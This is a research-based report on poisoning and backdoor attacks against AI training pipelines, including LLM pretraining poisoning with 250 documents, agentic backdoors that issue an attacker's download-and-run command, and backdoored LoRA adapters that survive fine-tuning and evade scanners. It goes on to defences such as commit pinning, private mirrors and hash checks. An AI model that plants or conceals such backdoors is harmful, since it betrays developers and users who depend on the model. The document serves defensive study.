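An attacker who controls a download can affect a model only once somebody trains on the download or loads it as a finished model. How much the attacker needs to alter depends on whether they control a few items in a huge dataset, a whole fine-tuning set or a finished model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) argue in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that "poisoning" is too broad a word, because the same attempt has different implications in pretraining data and in a fine-tuning set.

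### The 250-document result

Researchers studying poisoned pretraining data used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents might be enough. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

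They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They normally used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest model therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

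The backdoor made a model write gibberish when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many others can be measured only after further training. They measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

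The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked about as well in the largest model, even though the poisoned share of its data was less than a twentieth of the smallest model's. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, and the team thinks this may offset the extra clean text.

A second experiment used Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from partway through training. Souly's team resumed training from the halfway point and taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though the researchers varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%.

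### Why a count and a percentage give different risks

If 250 poisoned documents are enough for both the smallest and largest models in the main experiment, the largest is no harder to poison than the smallest. If an attacker instead needs 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest is more than 20 times harder. The smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens, so the attacker would need 12 million, or about 7,100 documents of the length Souly's team used. For the largest model, the same share is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents, which is about 600 times too many if 250 are enough.

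English Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so an attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the documents would fail even with control of every English article, while one who needed to poison only 250 documents could succeed with a very small fraction of those articles. The simulated attack on LAION-400M also needed only a tiny share of the pictures, although it planted no backdoor.

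Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as datasets grow, because a larger dataset offers more places to insert documents while the number required barely changes. But at the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments on web pages, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training data. Graf's team considers that feasible with automated posting, though it is far more work than posting on 250 pages.

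The percentage of training data that is corrupted remains the better measure of general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how corrupted training text affects a model's predictions on ordinary text, with no trigger involved. The loss of quality followed an approximate power law in the share of corrupted tokens. A few hundred bad documents can therefore teach a model one rare behaviour without harming its overall quality.

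### Follow-up experiments in 2026

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that gibberish is easy to teach and fairly harmless, and that the largest model in the experiment was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The result makes it more plausible that someone could poison a leading commercial model, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could teach one to steal data. Souly's team had acknowledged much of this. They had not tested complex behaviours, or whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

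Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, tested both in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, using three more stages of training on clean data: imitation of good examples, comparisons between better and worse answers, and practice on tasks with a reward for success. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program.

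The backdoor survived all three stages. The researchers drew 32 responses to each prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the command. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. The largest model produced the command in 50.9% of individual responses. With the other kind of trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 10.5% of prompts, and 1.8% of individual responses contained the command. Models with no poison in their training never produced it.

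Individual runs varied widely around these averages. Three training runs of the middle-sized model, identical except for their random seeds, had success rates from 24% to 84%. A developer who repeated the training might get a much weaker or stronger backdoor from the same poisoned data.

Hu's team also tried much smaller amounts of poison. The table gives the results for the less effective trigger after the last stage of training, with one run per row.

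| Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Prompts with a success in 32 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15 | 250 | 0.0003% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 15 | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 15 | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 | 40 | 250 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 1.7 | 40 | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 | 100 | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 100 | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
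| 4 | 100 | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

The more effective trigger did no better at the low end. With 250 documents, it had no success at any of the three sizes.

The two experiments differ too much for this to count as a failure to replicate the 250-document result. Hu's documents were about 200 tokens each, while Souly's averaged 1,680. Souly's 250 documents therefore contain about as much text as 2,100 of Hu's, and 2,500 of Hu's did leave a faint backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model. The behaviour Hu tried to implant was also harder to learn, and it had to survive three more stages of training.

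The table doesn't support a fixed count for this behaviour either. With the same 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts in the three models, and the share of poisoned data doesn't explain these results any better than the count does. Each row is a single run, so much of the difference may be chance. For now, the figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour measured straight after pretraining. None of these experiments shows that so few documents can make a finished agent do something dangerous.

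Studies also disagree on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu's main experiment, success rose with every increase in size. Graf and colleagues found the reverse for a different kind of poison, which made models favour one company over a rival and needed no trigger. At the 0.1% rate, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, shifted by 19 percentage points toward the favoured company during pretraining, and 2.6 points of that remained after clean training as a chat assistant. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

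One possible explanation is that ordinary training data contains plenty of text about well-known companies, which can correct a bias, but almost never contains a backdoor's trigger. Neither team tested this explanation. The largest models in the two studies had 4 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, so any claim about the leading commercial models is an extrapolation.

### Control of a whole fine-tuning set

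A company's fine-tuning set may hold only a few thousand examples, often from a single repository. Whoever controls the repository can alter as many of them as they like.

In separate experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that normally refuses harmful requests, to comply with them when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed.

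They found the same pattern when they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 0.09% of the largest dataset.

The team fitted a formula to the Llama results, in which *n* is the size of the fine-tuning set and *β* is the number of poisoned examples:

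success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

The exponent shrinks rapidly toward zero as *β* grows, so *n* soon stops mattering. For any given success rate, a dataset 100 times larger needs only three or four more poisoned examples. The researchers caution that other formulas would fit the same data, so this one is better read as a summary of their experiments than as a law. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how the victim trains the model. In one test with GPT-3.5-turbo, it ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model.

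These counts apply to backdoors, not to altered captions like those in the plant company's dataset. A backdoor's trigger is normally absent from clean data, so no clean example contradicts it. Foxgloves do appear in clean data, so if a stranger changed a few hundred captions and left thousands of correct ones, the model would train on conflicting labels and probably learn the more common one. Someone who controls the whole fernhollow repository can avoid this conflict by changing every foxglove caption in it, but someone who buys a few expired domains can't, because the correctly captioned pictures on other people's websites stay in the dataset.

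### Backdoors in shared adapters

An attacker who replaces a checkpoint or an adapter trains the replacement themselves, so they can use as much poisoned data as they want and test the result before uploading it. The victim never sees the training data and so can't filter it.

Feng and Tramèr showed in 2024 that a corrupted pretrained model can steal the data its users later fine-tune it on, according to a summary in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026). In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined attacks that use LoRA adapters, the kind of adapter people most often share for language models.

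Liu's team found that poisoned examples equal to 1–2% of an adapter's normal training data were enough to plant a backdoor. They tested one adapter for writing code and another for solving mathematics problems. In one test, the backdoor inserted a company's name into answers about an unrelated company. The name appeared in 85% of the relevant answers from the coding adapter and 92.5% from the mathematics adapter, up from none. The adapters' scores on their real tasks barely changed. For example, the coding adapter scored 0.194 on a programming benchmark, compared with 0.198 for a clean version.

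Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters meant to recognise malicious prompts. With 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training set, an adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model classified every malicious prompt containing the trigger as harmless. It still classified about 95% of ordinary prompts correctly. Ten poisoned examples had almost no effect on this model, but five were enough for a 58% success rate on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The study used a single small dataset, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other tasks.

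A backdoor can survive when users merge several adapters into one model, as they often do. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) re-tests a later version of Liu's attack, in which the attacker merges a backdoored adapter with a harmless one for a useful task. The merged adapter kept both the useful skill and the backdoor, and its accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the harmless adapter's. One of the models tested had refused at most 2% of harmful requests before the merge. Because it already complied with nearly all of them, high success rates on that model are weak evidence that a backdoor meant to make it comply had worked.

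### Backdoors after further fine-tuning

In the plant job, the company fine-tunes the base checkpoint on its own captions, which might erase a backdoor in the checkpoint. The engineer uses the adapter without further training to rewrite those captions, so a backdoor in the adapter could put altered text into the company's training data.

Clean fine-tuning weakens most backdoors. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that common types of backdoor lost 50–70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a similar loss, with the backdoor still working about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model's accuracy on that task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor, so its score gave no reason for suspicion.

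An attacker who expects the victim to train the model further can design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. Cui's team built one that kept over 99% of its effectiveness. They assumed a fairly careful victim, who fine-tunes first on clean examples of the task the backdoor targets and then on tasks from other fields.

*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) reports a comparable result for models that control robots. After clean fine-tuning, its backdoor succeeded 95.3% and 91.7% of the time in two sets of simulated tasks, and 79.8% of the time with real robots. An earlier method succeeded between 32% and 39% of the time. In both studies the researchers tested their own attacks and chose the fine-tuning tasks, so the attacks might work less well against a different victim. Even so, a company would be unwise to rely on its own fine-tuning to clean a checkpoint it doesn't trust.

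### What file scanners look for

Haryati and Zychlinski point out that scanners and the safetensors format deal with code that runs when a model loads, not with what the model does afterwards.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that appear in Protect AI's security database. The database covers three kinds of threat: code hidden in a saved file that runs when the file is loaded, unsafe operations that run while the model is in use, and backdoors. "Backdoor" here means a hidden change to the model's architecture, the structure of calculations that the weights fit into. A scanner can find such a change because the structure contains something that shouldn't be there.

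A backdoor added in training changes the values of a model's weights but not their number or arrangement. Any legitimate fine-tuning changes those values too, and no single weight contains the trigger or the unwanted behaviour in readable form. The false moon-landing fact in PoisonGPT also came from changed weight values. A clean scan is therefore almost no evidence that a model hasn't been poisoned.

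Users don't always act on warnings about threats that scanners can detect, either. Nguyen's team found that open-source projects referred to 3,757 of the flagged models, and that people had fine-tuned 419 other models from flagged ones. The recurring code patterns the team extracted from these projects showed no sign that developers checked where a model came from.

Some researchers are trying to detect learned backdoors from the weights. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) aims to classify an adapter without running it, but generally assumes that the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector. Lelle found a statistic that perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, its score fell from 1.0 to 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A hub would need to recalibrate such a detector for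 each base model, using adapters already known to be clean or poisoned.

### Whether filtering, later training and testing would catch it

Developers process their data, train in several stages and test the result. Each step can remove or reveal some kinds of poison.

Filters remove most poisoned web comments, but mainly because they remove most pages with comments. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5% of the pages with poisoned comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments, a difference the team did not consider significant. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf's tests, rewriting removed poison that produces gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false or biased claims survived, because a good rewrite preserves the text's meaning.

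Souly and colleagues offer some of the best evidence that later training weakens backdoors. In one Llama experiment, they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, and the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. They also tried to correct the models that switched to German: 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and a longer correction almost eliminated it in Pythia.

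Those corrective examples taught the models to answer German questions in English, so the researchers were training against a behaviour they already knew about. A company that doesn't suspect a backdoor wouldn't know what to correct. Hu's backdoor survived three stages of clean training that did not target it.

Ordinary tests are poor at finding backdoors because they don't include the trigger. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models in Hu and colleagues' study averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On prompts without the trigger, the finished agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of responses.

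Tests designed to find backdoors do better. Lelle gave adapters a range of unusual phrases and measured how much their answers changed. In a group of 34 adapters, the test identified every poisoned one when the phrases included something close to the trigger. When they didn't, it found 83–87% of the poisoned adapters and raised no false alarms. Unlike the weight statistic, the test worked on the larger model without recalibration. But the adapters did a simple task with two possible answers. A model that writes free text can misbehave in far more ways, so it would be harder to know what to look for.

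Hu's team recommends watching what an agent does, because such an attack has to issue a command before it can cause harm. Companies can restrict what the agent may run, or ask a person to approve risky commands. These measures wouldn't protect the plant company, because a caption model only produces text and a wrong plant name looks like an ordinary mistake. The plant company could catch the foxglove swap by testing the model on correctly labelled photographs of foxglove and comfrey, provided the labels didn't come from the fernhollow dataset.

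## Pinning a fetch to one revision

Pinning aims to keep substituted files out of the job, whereas testing can reveal poison after a model has trained on it. The plant company's engineer looks up the current commit of `northmoor/caption-base`, checks the model, and writes the commit's hash into the script as the `revision`. The script then requests those same files on every run, even if northmoor's owner, a thief with northmoor's token, or a new holder of the name later uploads different ones.

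### What a commit hash fixes

To compute a commit hash, Git hashes every file, then hashes the list of file names together with those hashes. Finally, it hashes a short record containing that result, the author, the date, a message and the hash of the previous commit. Changing one caption in the fernhollow dataset changes the hash of its file, and therefore the hashes of the list and the commit.

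The commit also fixes the weights, because it includes a pointer file with their SHA-256 hash. This is still true with Hugging Face's newer Xet storage, which splits large files into chunks. According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, the downloader uses the file's SHA-256 hash to look up which chunks to fetch.

Git's own hashes use an older function, SHA-1. Since 2017 researchers have been able to make two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, but only by preparing both files together. Nobody has publicly shown how to match the hash of a file somebody else has already published, which a stranger would need to do to replace northmoor's model under the old commit hash.

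The `revision` argument also accepts branches and tags, which the owner can move, and pull request references such as `refs/pr/1`, which may point to files from someone outside the organisation. Hugging Face requires commit hashes to be the full 40 characters, not the seven-character short form that Git tools often display. The example in Saraf and Balassiano's advice on pinning has only 16 characters, so it is probably a placeholder.

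A script that doesn't specify a revision can receive parts of two versions in one run, as in the Diffusers flaw, where the library made two separate requests. Checkmarx's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* notes that the user would have seen no warning.

### A takeover with a pin in place

Suppose the engineer had pinned the base model before northmoor's owners gave up their account name. A stranger then registers northmoor and publishes a new model called caption-base. The script still requests the old commit, but the stranger's repository doesn't contain it. The hub returns an error and the job stops without loading anything. If the stranger had copied the old repository with its full history, the request would succeed, but it would return the original files.

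The hash also helps if the model has only moved. After the takeover, the pinned request to northmoor fails, although the real model still exists under northmoor-labs. The engineer can change the name in the script and keep the hash. If northmoor-labs has that commit, that commit's files are the ones the engineer originally checked, even if northmoor-labs turns out to be somebody else's copy.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning, but they don't report testing a takeover against a pinned script. Given how Git works, there is little reason to doubt that the takeover would fail.

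People are the weaker point. An engineer who sees an error about a missing revision may delete the `revision` argument to get the job running again, and the next run would download the stranger's model. A team that pins its models should find out what happened to the repository when a commit is missing.

### What the local cache does

A cached copy doesn't give the same protection as a pin. According to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, if a script asks for the latest version and the owner has updated a file, the library downloads the new file and the script uses it, even though the old one is still on disk.

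Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* specifies that when a fetch names a full commit hash, the library goes straight to the cached folder for that commit, without needing to look up which commit a branch points to. If the file is there, the job can use it. A machine that has run the job before may therefore keep working after the original repository has disappeared, but a newly rented cloud machine would fail because it usually starts with an empty cache.

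The cache names each file after the hash the hub reported. The lookup checks that the file exists, but the guide describes no step that recomputes its hash, so somebody with write access to a shared cache could alter the weights and leave the name unchanged. The company could detect this by recomputing the files' hashes and comparing them with hashes it had stored elsewhere, which would also help if an intruder controlled the hub's servers.

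### How many projects pin

In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel checked whether public code pins its downloads. Among the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub, they found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's Transformers library. They automatically scanned these for downloads of models, datasets, single files and tokenizers (the components that split text into tokens). They counted a download as safe only if it specified a commit, not a branch or tag.

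They classified 1,618 repositories as unsafe, 48 as partially safe and 2 as safe. They counted 15,320 vulnerable files, about nine per repository.

Hinds and Kammel's headline on their site is that 99% of the repositories are misconfigured, but 1,618 out of 1,668 is 97%. Adding the partially safe repositories gives 99.9%, so the headline may be a loose version of that figure. They don't explain the headline or define "partially safe", which presumably means that a repository pins some downloads and not others. Either way, hardly any of these projects pin everything they fetch.

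Yasmin and colleagues found a higher rate, with 47 of the 401 projects they sampled (12%) specifying a model version. They also searched configuration files and READMEs, but every version they found was in the code. Their standard was looser because they accepted version tags as well as commits. Nearly half of the projects they sampled from used PyTorch Hub, where the line that loads a model can include a tag such as `v0.10.0`. They don't report tags and commits separately, so 12% is best treated as an upper limit on commit pinning in that sample.

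Automatic scans for missing version pins make mistakes. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) built a scanner for nine poor coding practices, including missing pins, and compared its results with files that people had labelled by hand. Of its 97 warnings about pins, 84 were correct, and it missed 14 of the 98 real cases. Across all nine practices, 60 of its 86 errors involved values it couldn't trace, such as a setting defined in another file.

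Hinds and Kammel used a different scanner, so these error rates don't apply directly. But even if 13% of their unsafe repositories actually pinned everything, about 84% of the whole sample would still be unsafe. Chenail-Larcher's study found 98 unpinned cases among 232 files, or 42%. This isn't a comparable estimate of how many projects pin, because it counts files instead of projects and includes models that run on a provider's servers, where the provider can change what a name refers to.

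None of these samples measures how often companies pin revisions in production. Popular GitHub repositories include research code and demonstrations, whose authors may want the newest model. A company that uses the same code can add a revision in its private configuration or load everything from its own storage, and a public scan would miss both. Yasmin's sample is somewhat closer to working software, because the team excluded tutorials and general toolkits and kept projects that use a model for a core function. Still, the team selected projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, which measure popularity, and the code dates from February 2024.

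The public figures still matter to companies because they build on public tools. NVIDIA's *utils.hf download utils* documents a download function in NeMo Curator, a toolkit for preparing training data. The revision argument is optional and defaults to the latest version of the main branch, so a company's download is unpinned unless it specifies a revision. Open-source projects seem to pin rarely, but the share of production training jobs that pin is unknown.

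Hinds and Kammel also wrote a check for Bandit, a free security scanner for Python code. The check, *B615*, flags Hugging Face downloads that have no revision or use a branch or a tag. A team can run it on every code change to keep out new unpinned downloads. It can't detect whether anybody examined the commit before pinning it.

### Bad first choices and missing pins

A pin keeps whatever revision the engineer chose, even if it was a bad one. Somebody who pinned the fake privacy filter that HiddenLayer exposed would have kept requesting the malicious revision until Hugging Face removed the repository. If a stranger had swapped the foxglove captions in the fernhollow dataset before the engineer pinned it, every later run would train on the swapped captions.

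The plant job also needs four pins, one each for the dataset, the base model, the adapter and the adapter's own base model. These pins don't cover the photographs. If the adapter's configuration file gives no version for its base model, the engineer can load that model separately at a chosen commit and then apply the adapter to it.

A correct pin works only if the software applies it to every file. vLLM, a program that runs language models for many users at once, did not always do this before version 0.22.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity and explains that an operator could pin a deployment and still receive some of its code or weights from an unpinned version.

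The full advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code*, lists seven places in vLLM where this happened. The clearest example is Kimi-Audio, a model that takes sound as input. vLLM fetched the main weights from the pinned commit but fetched the weights for the part that processes sound from the default branch of the same repository. A later change to that part could have altered the model's behaviour while the operator's records still showed the approved revision. vLLM also lets operators pin a model's code separately from its weights, and in two of the seven places it did not apply the code pin.

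The advisory doesn't report anyone tampering with a model this way. MITRE's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026) includes a June 2026 CISA assessment that lists no exploitation. The flaw is still serious for teams that pin, because they had followed the security advice and had no obvious sign that it hadn't fully worked.

An engineer can look for such gaps by running a pinned job once with an empty cache and then checking each repository's `refs` folder there. The library adds an entry to that folder whenever it downloads a file by branch or tag, according to Hugging Face's cache guide, so an entry for `main` would mean that some part of the job had requested the newest version. The cache also has a folder for every repository the job downloaded, so the engineer would see the second base model even without opening the adapter's configuration file. This check covers only downloads that use the standard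 cache, so it would miss the photographs and files from storage buckets.

### Updates that a pin holds back

Suppose northmoor finds that its model confuses foxglove with comfrey and uploads corrected weights. An unpinned job gets the correction on its next run, while a pinned job keeps the faulty weights until somebody changes the pinned hash.

A pin could stay unchanged for a long time. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of open-source projects that use pre-trained models. The models changed in 406 of 2,814 comparisons (14%), about a third as often as the projects' code libraries. Part of that gap probably comes from the method, because the library count includes version updates, but the model count covers only models that developers added, removed or replaced. It excludes moving a pin to a newer commit of the same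 model. The study therefore doesn't measure how old pins become, but it suggests that developers seldom revisit their choice of model.

*Exploring the Lifecycle and Maintenance Practices of Pre-Trained Models* (Koohjani and Costa, 2025) cites an analysis of more than 52,000 Hugging Face models in which 40.87% of updates to weights files were not reflected in the model's name. The engineer would therefore have to follow the repository's commit history to find updates, and test each new version before moving the pin. A program that automatically moved the pin to the newest commit would fetch untested changes, just as an unpinned fetch does.

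The delay is usually acceptable for a training job. The company trains its caption model a few times a year and can review its pins before each run. The delay matters more if the repository contains code with a security flaw, because the pinned version keeps the flaw.

### Private mirrors and allowlists

A commit hash identifies files but doesn't store them. If northmoor deletes the repository, or rewrites its history so that the pinned commit disappears, the job fails on any machine without a cached copy. That failure is useful if the job would otherwise load a stranger's model, but it still stops the company from training.

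For sensitive or production systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend copying the repository to a trusted location, such as a local disk, an internal registry or the company's own cloud storage. The company should scan and verify the files before copying them. Its jobs then load from this private mirror, so nothing that happens to the northmoor account can change or remove the files they load.

This works only if the mirror holds a fixed copy. A server that passes each request on to Hugging Face by name, or refreshes its copy by name every night, would also fetch the stranger's replacement. The company should therefore copy every repository the job needs at a chosen commit. It can also store the photographs, which would protect later runs from lapsed domains, although storage costs and copyright may make this impractical for a very large dataset.

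A mirror also keeps files that their publisher has withdrawn. LAION's withdrawal of LAION-5B, for example, didn't remove copies on private servers. A company with its own mirror has to watch for withdrawal notices and delete the affected files itself. It also has to keep control of the mirror's address, or someone else could take it over, as watchTowr did when it registered abandoned storage buckets.

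An allowlist restricts a company's jobs to loading only the models and datasets on the list. It would stop many lookalikes and most cases of model confusion, because the stranger's repository would not be on the list. A list of names alone doesn't stop a takeover, as Saraf and Balassiano's test on Vertex AI showed. If Google had recorded each verified model's commit hash alongside its name and deployed only that commit, the replacement would have failed to load.

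To draw up such a list, a company has to find every name its code uses. Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning the code for model references and reviewing each one like any other software dependency. The scan has to cover more than the lines that load models, because a name can also appear in a function's default settings or in a comment that somebody later copies into working code.

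## Checking downloaded data against published hashes

Pinning the fernhollow dataset fixes its captions and web addresses, but the photographs still come from other people's servers. The dataset's maintainer can publish a hash of each photograph next to its address, so that downloaders can check each file against its hash. Carlini and colleagues recommended this defence after showing that strangers could buy expired domains listed in large image datasets.

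When the maintainer adds a photograph to the list, a program downloads it and computes its SHA-256 hash. The maintainer publishes the hash with the photograph's address and caption. Months or years later, the downloader's program requests the same address, computes the hash of whatever the server sends, and compares it with the published one. If the hashes differ, the program drops the photograph and its caption.

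If a stranger bought the garden club's lapsed domain and served a picture of comfrey, the picture's hash would not match the published hash, so the plant company's program would discard the picture. The stranger could at most keep the foxglove photograph out of the training set, as a dead link would.

The program has to compute the hash before it resizes or crops the picture, because those steps change the file. The hash also has to come from the picture itself. LAION-5B once came with hashes of each address and caption, which stay the same whatever picture the server sends.

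### Six datasets and one downloader

After Carlini's team contacted them, the maintainers of Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B began to publish SHA-256 hashes of the images. The team also stored a backup of hashes online for datasets where it had the original images or something close to them.

For some of these datasets, nobody can be sure that the published hashes match the original images. LAION-400M came out in 2021, but nobody kept its image files, so its hashes presumably describe pictures that somebody downloaded later. LAION released the lists for LAION-5B in 2022 but didn't compute hashes until early 2023. If someone had bought a domain in between and replaced its pictures, LAION would have hashed the replacements as though they were the originals.

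Published hashes help only if the downloader compares them with the downloaded data. The researchers therefore added a verification option to img2dataset, the most popular tool for downloading these lists. The option is still off by default, and the current documentation, PyPI's *img2dataset*, lists `None` as the default for `verify_hash`. To turn the check on, a user has to specify which column of the list holds the hashes and the hash type.

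A separate setting, on by default, makes the tool compute the SHA-256 hash of every raw picture and store it beside the caption, but doesn't compare it with anything. A team that downloaded a dataset without checking it could still compare the stored hashes with the published ones, even though the tool has since resized the pictures.

The documentation describes verification as a step for users who want to be "extra safe", and its example uses MD5, an older hash function. *Trainwreck* (2023), a study of attacks that damage image classifiers, warns that attackers may easily alter a file to match an MD5 hash. The known practical attacks on MD5 require control of both files, so this warning seems too strong for a picture that somebody else published, though an attacker might have supplied the original too. *Trainwreck* recommends SHA-256, which avoids the problem.

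The number of people who turn the check on is unknown. The logs from the purchased domains can't show this, because the downloader's machine compares the hashes after the picture arrives.

Two older datasets suggest that few people check hashes unless their tools do it for them. The maintainers of PubFig and FaceScrub, both collections of celebrity faces, had already published cryptographic hashes when Carlini's team studied the datasets. Neither dataset had an official downloader, so people used scripts that others had written. Among the six most popular scripts for each dataset, the team found only one that could verify the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, but the PubFig script required users to run a separate program. These two datasets also had the largest shares of images on expired domains of any in the study.

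According to Hugging Face's *Build and load*, `load_dataset` can check the SHA-256 hashes of downloaded files, but this is also off by default. The default checks cover the list of files, the number of splits (such as training and test data) and the number of rows in each. A stranger who swapped "foxglove" and "comfrey" in the fernhollow captions would change none of these.

If a check fails, `load_dataset` stops with an error. According to the documentation, this probably means the dataset's author has changed the data. The documentation gives the setting that turns the checks off, and suggests using the dataset's page to ask for the expected values to be updated. Whoever controls the repository could presumably change those values along with the data, so the checks are better at catching incomplete downloads than malicious changes by the owner.

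### How much data a strict check discards

Websites often recompress pictures to save space, crop them, or replace them with sharper versions. These ordinary changes alter a picture's hash even though its subject stays the same.

Carlini's team compared the original images of Conceptual Captions 3M, downloaded in 2018, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of the 3.3 million originals, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those had the same hash. A strict hash check would therefore discard 1.8 million of the images still online and leave a third of the original set.

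Nearly all of the discarded pictures are probably harmless. In 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.08% of this dataset, or about 2,600 pictures. Strict checking discards roughly 700 pictures for each one that such a buyer would have controlled. When the team searched this dataset, the worst thing they found was the squatter's advertisement.

Still, 2,600 pictures are enough to matter. The LAION-400M experiment used a dataset more than 100 times larger, and 1,000 replacements were often enough to give one target picture the wrong label. A company that fears a targeted attack has good reason to accept the loss, but a research group that wants as many pictures as possible may not.

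The one-third figure is for a five-year-old list, and the team gave a match rate only for this dataset. If the pictures had disappeared or changed at a steady rate, the list would have lost about a fifth of its remaining matches each year. Someone who downloads a new dataset soon after its release should lose much less, and can then keep the files.

The losses probably also vary by site. If a large photo site recompresses all its pictures, the check removes every one of them, while pictures from a site unchanged since 2018 all pass. The surviving third may therefore not resemble the original dataset, so a company that uses strict checking has reason to examine it.

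### Hashes that tolerate small edits

A perceptual hash describes what a picture looks like instead of its exact bytes. To compute a typical one, software shrinks the picture to a tiny greyscale version and records the broad pattern of light and dark as a short string of bits. Compressing or resizing a photograph hardly affects that pattern, so the hash changes by a few bits at most. A downloader that accepts any close match could keep many of the 1.8 million changed pictures.

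The same tolerance helps an attacker, who can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash is close to the original's. Carlini and colleagues cite three studies of how to fool such hashes and conclude that switching to perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attack. An attacker can't approach a SHA-256 match gradually, because even a tiny edit produces a completely different hash.

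COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, which its makers included to allow for harmless changes to the images. These would probably catch the squatter's advertisement, or a careless buyer who replaced a picture of foxglove with one of comfrey. It is less certain that they would stop a careful attacker, whose picture would have to match the hash and also teach the model the wrong thing. Carlini's team didn't test how hard it is to do both. They left looser checks of this kind to future research and thought that protecting a dataset without losing so much of it would need a new idea.

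### Newer datasets and the Croissant format

The three 2023 datasets in the earlier table came without hashes, but CommonPool, released in April of that year, has them. It lists 12.8 billion image addresses with captions. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced CommonPool, describes its SHA-256 field as a "Safeguard for data poisoning".

Maintainers who can host the images themselves have the simpler option of packing them into archives and publishing one hash for each. PASS, a large image dataset without people in it, is available as archive files on Zenodo, a repository for research data. Changes to websites don't affect the pictures in an archive, so a strict check discards data only if the file has been damaged, updated or tampered with. Carlini's team called hosting a full copy the simplest defence, but considered it unrealistic for most of the datasets they studied.

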